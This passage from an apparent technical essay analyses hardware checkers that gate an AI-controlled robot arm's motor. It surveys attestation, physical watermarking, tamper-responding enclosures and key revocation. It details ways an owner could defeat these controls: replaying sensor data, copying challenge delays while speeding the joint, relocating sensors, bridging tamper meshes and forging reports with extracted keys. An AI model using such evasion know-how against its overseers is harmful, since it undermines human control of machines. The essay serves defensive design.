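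A regulator could reduce that problem by letting any competent manufacturer make compatible parts. Certificates already allow this in principle. The regulator would run the certificate authority, and a drive from any approved maker could be paired with the checker. But someone still has to authorise the pairing after each repair, and anyone with that power can also pair the motor with an unsafe drive.

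Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, show that a recovery procedure can weaken a lock. They count a control as non-bypassable only if every feasible way of causing the action goes through it, including updates, recovery procedures and replaced credentials. In their model of a protocol from their own company, the ordinary route to an action needs five separately controlled parties to cooperate, but a route that replaces certificates needs only three. The arm's pairing procedure should therefore be at least as hard to misuse as the motor is to replace, perhaps by requiring approval from both the manufacturer and the regulator.

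### When the checker fails

If the motor needs the checker, a broken checker stops the motor. Suppose a factory has 100 arms with six joints each, and each joint's checker fails on average once in 20 years. The factory would then have about 30 stoppages a year. With an enable line, a technician could bridge the faulty checker and finish the shift, but an enable line offers little protection because the checker can be bridged this way.

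Weapons designers face an extreme form of this conflict. The Department of Defense mentions an informal "always/never rule", under which a weapon must always work when authorised and never detonate otherwise. Modern designs favour "never" by using two independent switches, called stronglinks, to block the firing signal, so that if one is flawed, the other still blocks it. The elbow could likewise have two checkers that must both approve each movement, but that would roughly double the number of stoppages. If either checker could run the motor alone, stoppages would be rare, but the owner would need to compromise only one of them.

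A limited fallback is probably best for the elbow. The drive could turn the joint at up to 5 degrees per second without the checker, which is fast enough to free a trapped worker or clear the workspace but too slow for production. Some machines have no harmless fallback. Stopping a pump that delivers a vital drug may be worse than letting it carry out an unapproved command, so a designer should be much more cautious about entangling a checker with such a pump.

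### Delay in the control loop

Signing and checking each command takes time. Tefek, Esiner and colleagues (2023), in *Caching-based Multicast Message Authentication in Time-critical Industrial Control Systems*, note that industrial equipment may exchange thousands of messages a second, with very little time for each. They address this by doing most of the cryptography before the message exists.

Wagner, Serror and colleagues (2022), in *BP-MAC*, do this for messages of only a few bytes, about the size of a speed command. The sender and receiver share two keys, k₁ and k₂. In advance, each computes a secret tag for both possible values of every bit in a message. Between messages, they also compute a masking tag from a counter, n. When a command arrives, the sender only has to combine the tags for its bits, mᵢ, with the masking tag:

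tₙ = AES(k₁, 1 ‖ m₁) ⊕ AES(k₁, 2 ‖ m₂) ⊕ … ⊕ AES(k₂, n)

Here AES is a standard cipher and ⊕ is exclusive-or, one of the fastest operations a processor has. A two-byte command needs 512 bytes of stored tags. On small embedded boards, the method cut the processing overhead of short messages by more than a factor of ten. Wagner and colleagues assume that the attacker controls neither device. The arm's owner has both the checker and the drive, so their keys would also have to be protected from the owner.

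Variation in delay can be more troublesome than the delay itself, because a control engineer can allow for a constant lag. In tests of control messages for electrical substations, *RTS-ABAC* (2026) measured consistent round trips of less than 6 milliseconds without security checks, and found that checking permissions made the times fluctuate more. An elbow moving at 90 degrees per second turns about half a degree in 6 milliseconds. The delay should vary much less on a short, dedicated link between checker and drive than on a substation network.

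If the checker generates the phase timing itself, no command has to travel from one chip to another, so no messages need signing. But the checker then has to control the motor's currents thousands of times a second as well as apply its rule, which adds code to verify and ways for a bug to stop the arm.

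## Can measured motion show that the checker's decisions took effect?

Locks on the drive and motor make the checker harder to bypass, but an owner who succeeds has a robot arm that moves without the checker's approval. The elbow's motion may then be the only sign of the bypass. If the regulator could compare that motion with what the checker approved, it would have evidence about the last link of the actuation path that neither a firmware hash nor a monitored wire can provide.

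### A hash in the order of movements

Most factory machines run on a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and switches actuators in a repeating cycle. PLCs usually lack the security hardware that ordinary attestation needs. *Code Integrity Attestation for PLCs using Black Box Neural Network Predictions* (2021) explains that some researchers therefore attest a controller by comparing its behaviour with a mathematical model of how it should behave.

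*PAtt* (2019) combines this approach with a hash of the controller's memory. It depends on operations whose order makes no difference to the result. An arm that has to open its gripper and turn its wrist before picking up a part can do either first. The hash decides the order, and each order leaves a different trace in the sensor readings. A simplified version, with one bit for each pair of operations, would work like this:

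1. The verifier sends a nonce. The controller hashes its program and data together with the nonce, and keeps the first k bits.
2. The controller assigns each bit to a pair of interchangeable operations, A and B. For a 0 it performs A first, and for a 1 it performs B first.
3. The arm does its work, and the sensors record the motion.
4. The verifier uses a model of the arm to predict the trace for each order. It finds the better match for each pair and so recovers the k bits.
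5. The verifier computes the same hash from its own copy of the approved program and data. If the bits agree, the controller passes.

As in ordinary attestation, the nonce prevents replay.

The number of interchangeable operations limits how much of the hash can fit into one cycle. If n operations can run in any order, there are n! possible orders, which can carry log₂(n!) bits. Five operations give 120 orders, or just under 7 bits. A full 256-bit hash would need 58 operations, so a practical verifier would shorten the hash or spread it over several cycles.

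The researchers built the system on a real PLC that controlled a robot arm. It detected attackers who changed the PLC's logic to alter the process, reported false sensor readings, or did both, with 97% accuracy. That figure doesn't show how the errors divide between missed attacks and false alarms. If 3% of checks failed when there was no attack, hourly checks would produce about five false alarms a week.

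This method gives the regulator evidence of what drives the motor, which a signed report from the checker can't. If another controller commands the elbow, the elbow will move in the right order only if that controller guesses or copies the order. One weakness is that malware on a PLC could keep a clean copy of the original program and hash that instead. The arm's checker is better protected, since its boot code and signing key are in hardware.

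In *RapidAtt*, Athar, Aman and Sikdar object that *PAtt* needs a detailed model of the physical process, which limits how widely people can use it. An arm with a heavier gripper or a worn gearbox moves a little differently, so someone has to keep the model up to date. Their method uses no physical model. Every 10 seconds, it compares randomly chosen sections of the PLC's program with a stored copy. Each comparison takes about 12 milliseconds. The method is much easier to install on an old controller, but it provides evidence only about the program, not the motor.

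### Attesting the path of an arm

In *TAT*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) attest the movement itself. They define trajectory integrity as an arm's motion conforming to its intended path. Earlier methods check the data a processor uses or the route it takes through its code, and Yao and colleagues point out that neither describes motion. An attacker can spoil a product by changing the arm's positioning or dynamics.

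Their framework represents the intended motion as a Timed Motion Event Graph and combines event records with joint measurements to verify what the arm did. If a program tells the elbow to turn 40 degrees at 60 degrees per second, the turn should take about 0.67 seconds, ignoring acceleration. At 300 degrees per second it would take about 0.13 seconds, so the movement would end far too early.

Yao and colleagues built a hardware and software prototype on an open-source robot arm and ran real task programs on it. Attestation added at most 2.30% to memory use and 0.14% to execution time, so a 10-second task would take at most 14 milliseconds longer. The prototype was also effective when they changed various motion-related parameters.

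These overheads are very low, and the method would suit an arm that repeats a fixed program. If an AI controller plans each movement afresh, there is no fixed path to compare the measured motion against. The checker could instead sign a log of the commands it approves, and that log would serve as the intended path.

Either way, the verifier needs true readings from the joints. A factory arm may make the same movement thousands of times a day, so an old recording of its readings looks much like a new one. An owner could play back yesterday's readings while the elbow runs at three times the approved speed.

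### A secret signal in the commands

Control engineers took up the problem of falsified sensor readings after Stuxnet, the malware that targeted Iranian nuclear facilities. *Detecting integrity attacks on control systems using robust physical watermarking* (Weerakkody, Mo and Sinopoli, 2014) explains that replayed measurements from a system in a steady state are statistically correct, so they can get past ordinary detectors. With physical watermarking, the controller adds a small secret random signal to its commands. *Physical Authentication of Control Systems* (Mo, Weerakkody and Sinopoli, 2015) describes how this can be used to detect counterfeit sensor outputs. A recording can be distinguished from true readings because it shows the machine's response to an old signal instead of the current one.

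Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues (2025), in *DynaMark*, give the statistical test in a general form. For a single joint it reduces to

u* = u + φ

r = y − ŷ

g = r² / q

where u is the intended command, φ is the random signal and u* is the command that the motor receives. The detector predicts a reading, ŷ, from u* and subtracts it from the actual reading, y. The difference, r, is the residual, and q is its variance when nothing is wrong. With several sensors, r becomes a vector and the test becomes g = rᵀQ⁻¹r, where Q is the matrix of variances and covariances.

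If the readings are honest and the noise follows a normal distribution, g follows the chi-squared distribution. For one sensor, g exceeds 7.88 in only 0.5% of samples, so a detector might set its alarm there. During a replay, the residual is approximately

r ≈ e + h(φ_old − φ)

where e is ordinary noise, h is how strongly the reading responds to a command, and φ_old is the random signal from the time of the recording. The variance rises from q to

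q + h²(U_old + U)

where U_old and U are the variances of the two random signals. Without a watermark, both are zero and the replay looks exactly like normal operation.

If the watermark makes the variance nine times as large, a replayed reading exceeds 7.88 about 35% of the time, and ten replayed readings have about a 99% chance of raising at least one alarm. But a sensor that takes 1,000 readings a second would also raise about five false alarms a second when nothing is being replayed. A practical detector therefore has to accumulate evidence over many readings instead of stopping the machine at the first alarm.

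Aftabi and colleagues tested this on a small stepper motor with a control system similar to a 3D printer's. The simulated attacker replayed old position readings while reversing the commands. The detector's estimated probability of an attack reached 1 within five samples.

A stronger watermark detects a replay sooner but disturbs the work more, so the system adjusts the strength as it runs. In a simulation of a Siemens machine-tool controller, it detected a replay in about one time step on average. A version trained only for detection detected the replay immediately but disturbed the motion about 100 times as much. A version trained only to save energy took 34 steps.

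The random signal doesn't have to be continuous. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) includes simulations of a one-joint robot with a watermark that takes only two values. The signal's statistics don't have to be secret either. According to *Sequential Detection of Deception Attacks in Networked Control Systems with Watermarking* (2018), an attacker may know how the controller generates the signal, as long as they don't know the signal itself.

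Detection is harder when the sensor is a camera. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a UR5, an industrial robot arm, reaching for a target while avoiding a person's arm. The attacker replaced the live camera images with recorded ones. The detector caught 29 of 30 replays after they began when a watermark was used, and none without one. The detector also wrongly flagged 6 of 30 clean runs.

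The detector's median delay was 1.23 seconds. An elbow turning at 300 degrees per second would move 369 degrees in that time if the joint allowed it. A detector this slow could give a regulator useful evidence of a bypass, but it couldn't be relied on to protect someone standing beside the arm.

### A motion challenge for the elbow

Researchers mostly use watermarking to check whether sensor readings are genuine. The regulator also wants to know whether the checker's commands drive the motor, and a random variation can help show this. If the elbow's motion contains a variation that only the checker could have chosen, the checker's output must be influencing the motor somehow.

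A short delay would be a convenient variation, since the checker's job is already to release commands or hold them back. For each command it approves, the checker could draw a random bit, release the command at once for a 0, and hold it for 50 milliseconds for a 1. An arm that makes one movement every two seconds would lose just over 1% of its working time. An untested but plausible procedure is:

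1. The regulator sends a nonce to the checker and to an independent motion sensor on the elbow.
2. The checker draws k random bits and applies them to the next k movements it approves.
3. The sensor records the motion, signs the record together with the nonce, and sends it to the regulator.
4. Once the regulator has the sensor's record, it asks the checker for the bits. The checker signs and sends them, along with the commands it approved and the time each one arrived.
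5. The regulator compares the two records.

The bits have to stay secret until the sensor's record has been received, because both devices' messages may travel through the AI controller, which could otherwise pass the bits to whatever is really driving the motor.

A second controller that doesn't know the bits, and can't observe the checker's output, matches all of them with probability

P = 2⁻ᵏ

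This is 1 in 1,024 for ten movements and about 1 in a million for twenty.

Sensors make mistakes, so the regulator shouldn't insist on a perfect match. If the sensor reads each delay correctly 98% of the time, a correctly connected arm gets all twenty right only two-thirds of the time. Allowing up to two errors raises its pass rate to 99.3%, assuming the errors are independent. The chance of a lucky guess rises too:

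P = (1 + 20 + 190) / 2²⁰ ≈ 1 / 5,000

The three numbers in brackets are the ways to make no errors, one error and two errors in twenty bits.

A longer test can make a lucky guess as unlikely as the regulator wants, but guessing is probably not the main danger. If one in ten bypasses can copy the delays, about one in ten will pass no matter how many bits the test uses. To lower that rate, the regulator has to make the delays harder to copy.

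### How an owner could pass

**Using the bypass between tests.** An owner who sees the nonce arrive can switch the motor back to the checker for a minute and then switch it away again. Surprise helps only if it is real. If the bypass is active for a fraction s of the time and the regulator makes n tests at random moments, the chance of catching it at least once is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

Thirty tests have a 79% chance of catching a bypass that is in use 5% of the time. If the owner has even a few seconds' warning of a test, that chance may be close to zero.

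Having the checker vary every movement and the sensor record all day would be better than running separate tests, because the regulator could choose afterwards which hours to examine. At a hundred two-byte readings a second, the sensor would record about 17 megabytes a day. It could also send its signed readings to the checker, which would compare them with its own commands and include the largest difference in its attestation report.

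The owner can connect a second controller to the checker's output, wait for each command and start the elbow at the same moment, but turn it at 300 degrees per second instead of 60. Because every delay would be correct, the regulator has to compare the whole movement with the approved one. After a tenth of a second, the elbow should have turned 6 degrees but has turned 30. If the readings normally vary by about 0.1 degrees, g is (24 / 0.1)², or 57,600, far above the threshold of 7.88.

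The same comparison would expose movements that the owner adds when the checker has released no command. The checker is in the path only if its commands reach the motor, which the delays show, and no other commands do, which the comparison of the whole motion shows. An owner might still add a few per cent of extra speed undetected, since the regulator has to allow for changes in load and wear, but that gains much less than tripling the speed.

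Researchers at Georgia Tech found that an attacker can alter a robot's path unnoticed by changing its commands and falsifying its reported position to match. On the elbow, equipment between the checker and the motor could triple every speed and divide every reading by three. A watermark might not reveal this, because its random signal would come back at the expected size. An owner could also leave the checker connected to nothing and use the same kind of model as the detector to calculate the expected readings.

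Watermarking research generally excludes attackers with as much access as the arm's owner. Parameshwaran and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot observe the random signal, but the owner can measure it at the checker's output pins. Encrypting the readings sent to the regulator doesn't help if they are already false. *Seeing is Not Believing* (Shen, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which authenticated readings from a real robot arm showed a normal task while the arm did something else. The attacker's code had replaced the readings before the robot's software authenticated them. A sensor that signed its own readings would make this kind of substitution much harder.

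A sensor that signs its own readings can still be on the wrong joint. The owner can attach it to a spare motor on a bench, connect that motor to the checker and drive the elbow with something else. The spare motor carries out every command and reproduces every delay, and all the signatures are valid. This is a form of the cuckoo attack that uses a genuine sensor instead of a genuine security chip.

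### Sensors that would narrow the gap

Each of these deceptions calls for a somewhat different sensor:

| What the owner does | Sensor that would help | What the owner might try next |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the bypass between tests | A recorder with its own battery that runs continuously and numbers its records, so that a gap shows | Blame the gaps on maintenance or a flat battery |
| Copies the delays and adds speed | An encoder on the elbow's output side, or a gyroscope on each side of the joint | Stay just inside the permitted error |
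| Falsifies the readings | A sensor that measures and signs inside one sealed housing | Extract the sensor's key, or move the sensor |
| Moves the sensor to another joint | A sensor built into the elbow's structure, or a camera or microphone that covers the whole arm | Rebuild the joint, or stage a scene for the camera |

The sensor needs its own battery because an owner who runs the arm from a second drive may switch off the checker and everything that shares its power supply. The sensor would still record the elbow moving, and the regulator could see that the checker had approved nothing at the time. Two gyroscopes are necessary because one on the forearm also picks up the shoulder's motion. Subtracting the reading from the gyroscope on the upper arm leaves the elbow's speed.

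A sensor that stands apart from the arm is harder to fool by moving a motor to a bench. *WaveVerif* (2025) describes a system that records a robot's movements with a nearby microphone and compares the sound with recordings of legitimate movements. It validated single movements with over 80% accuracy. Such a sensor could still be useful if its results were combined over many movements. If it read each random delay correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, and the regulator required 68 matches in 100, an arm that followed the delays would pass more than 99% of the time, and a guesser would pass about once in 5,000 attempts.

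Cameras could also measure the motion. *ViSTR-GP* (2025) estimates a robot's state from images to detect attacks, and describes a test line with five industrial arms. *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking* (2025) aims to detect a watermark in a robot's motion without access to the robot's internal state. A camera would have to see the elbow clearly enough to measure a 50-millisecond delay, which is only one and a half frames at 30 frames a second, so a faster camera or a longer delay would probably be necessary. The factory may also object to having its production line filmed all day.

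A regulator with a trustworthy motion sensor could check the arm's speed limit directly, since 300 degrees per second is too fast whichever controller ordered it. For this simple rule, the sensor may be more useful than any evidence about the checker, although it detects a violation only after the elbow has moved. Other rules depend on things that motion doesn't reveal. A limit might apply only while a person is nearby, and a DNA synthesizer's pumps may move in much the same way for a harmless sequence as for a dangerous one. For those rules, the regulator still has to verify that the machine carried out what the checker approved and nothing else.

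## How much can tamper detection guarantee when the owner can open the device?

Most of the defences described so far depend on a secret stored inside a housing, such as the checker's signing key, the key it shares with the drive, or the recorded fingerprint of a wire. The factory owner has the robot arm, tools and unlimited time to open the housing. Engineers protect such secrets with tamper-responding enclosures, which detect an attempt to open them and erase the keys inside. But an enclosure protects only its contents, and the elbow motor is usually outside it.

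### Meshes, sensors and zeroization

The main sensor is often a conductive mesh, a long thin wire folded back and forth until it covers every side of the box. A circuit measures the wire's resistance. A drill that cuts the wire stops the current, and one that joins two neighbouring strands shortens the current's path and lowers the resistance. Manufacturers may set the mesh in hard resin, so that scraping away the resin also tears the wire.

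The alarm has to tolerate some variation in resistance, say up to 2% as temperature changes and the wire ages. An attacker who bridges 10% of the wire would then set off the alarm, but one who bridges 1% wouldn't, and may have made a hole big enough for a probe. Designers can make the strands finer, compare several meshes with each other, or vary the layout from unit to unit so that an attacker can't practise on a spare.

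Other sensors can detect attacks that a mesh might miss. A light sensor detects light entering a dark enclosure, and a pressure sensor detects a leak in a sealed one. Temperature sensors are included because some memory chips, when very cold, keep their contents for a while after losing power. Voltage sensors are included because an unusual supply voltage can make a processor skip an instruction.

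The owner can switch off the mains, so a battery has to keep the sensors running. It also powers the memory that holds the most important secret. Zeroization, the automatic erasure of keys, then works like this:

1. The chip keeps one master key in memory that needs constant power. It encrypts its other secrets, including the attestation key, with the master key.
2. When a sensor trips, a circuit overwrites the master key and cuts the memory's power. The key is only 256 bits long, so this takes a tiny fraction of a second.
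3. Nobody can now decrypt the other secrets, and the chip can no longer sign a report.

The chip maker AMD offers a monitoring block of this kind, according to its *Physical Security* (2024). The block monitors the chip's debugging port, can erase a key in battery-backed memory, and has inputs for alarms from elsewhere in the machine. A switch under the motor drive's cover could use one of those inputs, but the arm's builder has to connect it.

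Tegmark and Omohundro suggest going further in some cases, with fuses that disable the hardware and a physical counterpart of zeroization that destroys dangerous chemicals or biological materials when someone breaks in. They accept that an attacker with enough energy can destroy any device, and that a self-destruct mechanism gives a saboteur an easy way to disable a machine.

False alarms also erase keys. If each checker erased its keys by mistake once in 50 years on average, a factory with 100 six-jointed arms and one checker per joint would lose 12 checkers a year. A flat battery can erase the keys just as drilling into the device does. The arm should therefore respond to an erased key as it does to a rejected command, by holding the joint still.

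### The four levels of FIPS 140-3

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware and software that hold keys and use them. NIST, the US standards institute, adapted its tests from an international standard, ISO/IEC 24759. The physical requirements, as AMD and the testing company atsec (2019) summarise them, become stricter over four levels:

| Level | Physical requirement | What it would mean for the arm's owner |
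|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade parts with an ordinary protective coating | Nothing stops or records an intrusion. |
| 2 | Tamper evidence, and an opaque covering | An inspector could see that someone had opened the module. |
| 3 | A strong enclosure that resists probing through its openings, and sensors on removable covers and doors that trigger immediate zeroization | Lifting the lid erases the keys. |
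| 4 | Tamper detection and response over the whole enclosure, and protection against deliberately induced faults | Drilling through a side wall should erase the keys too. |

Requirements for extreme temperatures and voltages begin at Level 3, where the module must either have circuits that respond to such conditions or pass laboratory tests under them. Level 4 requires the circuits. The standard also covers non-invasive attacks, which extract a secret without opening the module, for instance by measuring small changes in its power consumption. Levels 1 and 2 require documentation of the defences against these attacks, and Levels 3 and 4 require tests.

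A regulator should want Level 4, because an owner with a machine shop would probably go through the walls instead of opening the lid. Even then, the certificate is evidence that the module protects its keys, but it doesn't cover the wire from the module to the motor. A secure chip also doesn't make the enclosure around it secure. AMD notes that the equipment manufacturer supplies the coatings and enclosures and is responsible for those requirements.

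### Putting the drive and the motor in the box

If the enclosure contained the checker, the drive and the motor, the owner couldn't reach the wiring between them without erasing the keys. The difficulty is heat. Suppose the elbow's drive handles 1 kilowatt and turns 5% of it into heat, or 50 watts. In a closed steel cabinet, the air inside becomes warmer than the air outside by about

ΔT = P / (k × A)

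where P is the heat in watts, A is the cabinet's surface in square metres, and k is roughly 5.5 for painted steel. A box measuring 20 by 20 by 10 centimetres has a surface of 0.16 square metres, so the rise is 57 degrees Celsius. In a hall at 30 degrees, the drive would sit in air at 87, which is too hot for most electronics of this kind. Vents would cool it, but they also admit probes.

The designer could press the hot components against a thick metal wall that carries the heat out. But the mesh has to cover that wall too, and the resin around the mesh conducts heat badly. One millimetre of ordinary resin over a patch 10 centimetres square would make the components about 25 degrees hotter at 50 watts.

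The motor adds its own heat, and the mesh can't close completely because the motor's shaft has to leave the box. The owner could also leave the sealed unit untouched and clamp a second motor to the joint from outside, or unbolt the whole unit, fit an ordinary motor in its place and keep the sealed one sending reports from a bench. A sensing wire through the mounting bolts would help against unbolting, since removing the unit would then erase its keys, but it wouldn't detect a second motor clamped to the joint.

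Maintenance is another problem, because bearings, brakes, encoders and batteries wear out. If each of the factory's 600 joints needs opening every four years, that makes 150 openings a year. After each one, somebody has to load new keys, register the unit and reseal it. At $500 each time, this would cost $750 per arm per year, which is a lot to spend on preventing a bypass that might earn the owner $5,000. The person resealing the unit could also install a bypass before closing it.

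A smaller enclosure is probably more practical. The checker and the drive's microprocessor give off little heat and seldom need repair, so they could share one sealed module, with the power switches outside. The owner could then no longer reach the command wire or the drive's keys. But the pulses that control the switches would still leave the module on ordinary wires. The owner could also connect the motor to another drive, so the cheapest bypass would still cost about as much as a new drive.

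A benchtop DNA synthesizer is a better candidate for a tamper-detecting enclosure. It stays in one place, its pumps are small, and no powerful shaft has to pass through the enclosure wall. But reagents and waste still have to pass through it, and technicians need access to clean the machine.

### Can anyone prove that the sensors miss nothing?

Tegmark and Omohundro want a proof that the sensors detect every possible attack. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. From this they infer that a safety property without a proof must have some way to fail, which a sufficiently powerful AI may well find.

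The theorem applies only within the axioms. If the axioms describe a box and a drill, the lack of a proof may point to a way of drilling in undetected. A completed proof rules out the drill, but not an X-ray beam that the axioms leave out. Write A for the set of attacks that are physically possible, M for those in the model and D for those that the sensors detect. A proof can establish

M ⊆ D

which means that the sensors detect every attack in the model. The regulator wants A ⊆ D, and to get there also needs

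A ⊆ M

which means that the model includes every possible attack. This is a claim about the world. A new attack can refute it, but no proof inside the model can establish it.

Critics think the model will always fall short of the physical device. Engineers can prove things about a design, but an individual box may have a thin patch in its resin or a cracked solder joint. Inspectors would have to take the box apart to confirm that it matched the design in every detail, and the owner could alter it the day after they left. Tegmark and Omohundro take hidden flaws seriously, and cite a malicious chip design in which a rare instruction gradually charges a concealed capacitor until it opens a backdoor. They call for protected manufacturing and for hardware that is easy to inspect.

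Another objection matters less here. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a critique published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the biological modelling behind some of these proposals as "wildly past the state of the art". That modelling is needed if somebody has to prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, but not if a synthesizer simply refuses any sequence without a regulator's signature. The model then has to cover only the hardware that enforces the refusal, which is still difficult.

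Omohundro defends the goal in the discussion below Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI* (2024), a list of projects for this research programme. He says that drones, humanoid robots and autonomous vehicles are likely to need provable constraints, and that any security claim is relative to a specified class of attackers. For the most critical infrastructure, he would include every agent that obeys the laws of physics. He grants that an attacker may work at a deeper level than the model covers. For example, a structural engineer's calculations fail if someone tampered with the steel during manufacture, and some patterns of reading computer memory can flip bits in neighbouring rows, which checking the digital logic would not reveal. He proposes adding those weaknesses to the model.

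Omohundro also points out that a proof needs only bounds that are certain to contain the real behaviour, so nobody has to simulate the device exactly. But bounds can be too wide to be useful. In his example, x lies between 0 and 1, and the simplest method puts x − x between −1 and 1, although it is always 0. Better methods give tighter bounds. The mesh has a similar problem, because a check with a 2% tolerance would miss a bridge that changes the resistance by 1%. Trying to prove that mesh secure would be useful even if nobody ever finds a proof against every attack, because the failure would show the designer that the mesh was too coarse.

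Both sides accept that a proof is only as good as its model, but they disagree about whether a model of a physical device can ever be complete. Physicists have equations that agree with every experiment anyone has done at everyday energies. Nobody can solve them for a whole circuit board, so engineers use approximations, and each approximation leaves something out. Tegmark and Omohundro list bounding those errors as an open problem, and Omohundro expects AI to do much of the work. AI systems have since become very good at proving theorems, which removes one obstacle. Deciding what belongs in the model is a separate problem, and because of it I think the critics have the stronger argument about whether a proof can cover "every" attack.

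A bet about a much simpler device, a mechanical lock, may give some evidence. Goldhaber and Omohundro propose a lock that is provably impossible to pick, perhaps because the part that reads the key's shape is isolated from the part that checks it. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a sceptic, staked $10,000 against $1,000 that it wouldn't happen. To win, the supporter who took the bet needs a verified design and three working copies by the end of 2026, and experts must then try and fail to pick them by the end of 2027. He later put his chances below 10%, because no relevant project had started. Another participant asked whether a motorised key with pressure sensors would count as a pick, so the completeness problem arises even in a device with only a few moving parts.

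Srimokla and Petrie avoid the problem by claiming to stop only hobbyists and small teams with a machine shop. A regulator can test that claim by hiring such teams to attack sealed units. If 30 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate is below about 10%, with 95% confidence. This result would come from attacks on real devices, but it would apply only to attackers of that kind using that year's methods.

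### What one stolen key is worth

Rezabek and colleagues note that the 2025 attacks that extracted attestation keys from server processors cost less than $1,000. Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix. Some of the affected processors hold the attestation key in main memory, outside the processor. A checker that keeps its key and program on one chip should avoid that weakness, but not all others.

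Signing is only a computation, so someone who has copied the key to a laptop can answer every nonce the regulator sends, even if the checker has been removed or destroyed. A tamper-responding enclosure therefore has to stop every attempt to extract the key, because one successful extraction is enough to fake all later responses.

How far the damage spreads depends on how many devices the key can speak for. If the maker put the same key in every checker, one theft would compromise them all. With N checkers in the field and a chance p that someone extracts the key from any one of them, the chance of at least one theft is

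1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each of 10,000 checkers independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of having its key extracted, the chance that at least one key is extracted is about 63%. Giving each checker its own key limits the damage, provided the verifier checks identities. A forged report carries the identifier of the chip the key came from, so a thief with the key from checker 4711 can impersonate that checker indefinitely, but not checker 4712. If the verifier accepts a report from any genuine checker, the thief could use that one key to forge reports for every arm in the factory.

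Revoking a stolen key's certificate limits the damage over time. The authority that issued the certificate adds it to a list of certificates that verifiers must refuse. Sakurai warns that revocation through the processor's maker can be slow, because someone has to report the theft and the maker then has to act. His design lets the organisation that runs the machines revoke its own endorsement immediately, and checking the list took less than a millisecond. For the arm, the regulator should keep the list, because the owner may be the one who stole the key.

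Nobody can revoke a key before suspecting that it is stolen. If the arm reports n times a day, the number of forged reports that the regulator accepts is

F = n × (t₁ + t₂)

where t₁ is the number of days until someone discovers the theft and t₂ is the number of days until verifiers have the updated list. With hourly reports, a discovery after six months and a one-week delay for the list, F is about 4,500. A counter in each report would help if the genuine checker and the forger were both reporting, because the same number would turn up twice. It wouldn't help if the owner had retired the genuine checker, so the regulator might need a physical inspection to find out.

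### When the signature algorithm fails

An enclosure keeps the private key secret, but the signature also depends on a mathematical problem being too hard to solve. Anyone who solves it can calculate private keys from public ones and forge reports for every device that uses the algorithm, without opening any of them. Revoking individual keys would not help, because a new key for the same algorithm would be just as weak.

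On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, so a manufacturer can't tell whether its checkers are affected. They say the weaknesses are no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies are moving their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

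Moving to the new standards doesn't settle the matter for good. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that separate research by Anthropic weakened the mathematics behind two of them, including the signature standard ML-DSA. Anthropic found no practical break but said it was somewhat less confident in the two standards over the long run. Earlier in the year, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, another post-quantum signature scheme, which was not used in any production system.

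A robot arm may work for 20 years, so its designer should assume that at least one of its algorithms will need replacing. The US National Security Agency told operators of sensitive government systems on 2 December to list the public-key algorithms they use and to decide what to do about equipment they cannot update. It also warned that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later, as DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports. A sealed checker could easily be in that category. To change its signature algorithm without breaking the seal, it would need the following:

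- **Spare memory.** The signature in the worked example of an Arm attestation report is 64 bytes long. The smallest version of ML-DSA produces signatures of 2,420 bytes, which would lengthen that report from 332 bytes to 2,688. A chip with a few kilobytes of memory may not manage it.
- **A second way to verify updates.** If the chip accepts new firmware on the strength of one algorithm, and that algorithm fails, an attacker can sign an update as convincingly as the maker can. The boot code in read-only memory should therefore also require a signature of a different kind from the start. NIST has standardised some that depend only on hash functions.
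- **A new attestation key, made inside the chip.** The old key can sign the new public key, so that the maker knows which checker it belongs to and can certify it. This works only while the old algorithm is still sound. Afterwards, anyone could forge that signature, and an inspector would have to visit each arm.
- **A verifier that can insist on both signatures.** During the changeover, a forger would then have to break two algorithms. The regulator also needs a date after which it refuses the old one, or an attacker could go on using that alone.

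The drive needs the same treatment if it uses certificates to authenticate the checker. The short codes on individual commands are less exposed, since they can use AES, a cipher that depends on a shared secret instead of a public key. Anthropic's July research also found a new attack on AES, but only on versions with fewer rounds of scrambling than the full cipher.

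## What has happened with regulated devices whose owners want to bypass the control?

Engineers can attack a tamper mesh or a paired motor in a laboratory, but only long use shows how often owners bypass a control. Alcohol interlocks in cars, tachographs in trucks and interlocked guards on factory machines have each been in use for decades. In all three cases, the person who has the device gains time, money or freedom by bypassing the control, as the factory owner would by bypassing the robot arm's checker.

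The percentages below can't be ranked against each other because the interlock figures come mostly from device logs, the tachograph figures from official checks, and the guard figures from estimates by safety staff.

### Alcohol interlocks in cars

An alcohol ignition interlock keeps a car from starting until the driver gives a breath sample below a set alcohol level. American courts and licensing agencies require interlocks for people convicted of drink-driving. Like the arm's checker, the interlock gates a motor, and it has the same weakness because the starter can turn without it.

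Under the US road-safety agency NHTSA's *Model Specifications for Breath Alcohol Ignition Interlock Devices (BAIIDs)* (2013), an interlock must record evidence of a bypass but doesn't have to make one impossible. In one test, the laboratory starts the engine by electrically bypassing the interlock, and the interlock's log must show "ignition on with no breath test". In another, the laboratory starts the car by pushing it and runs the engine for at least two minutes, because a manufacturer had pointed out that some designs take that long to detect a running engine. To pass, the interlock has to monitor the engine itself as well as its own commands to the starter.

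Several other features support the log:

- Seals show whether someone has disconnected the interlock from the ignition.
- Five to seven minutes after the car starts, the interlock asks for another breath sample, so a sober friend at the kerb is not enough. The log flags a missed or failed retest.
- If the driver switches the engine off after the request, the car won't start again without a service call.
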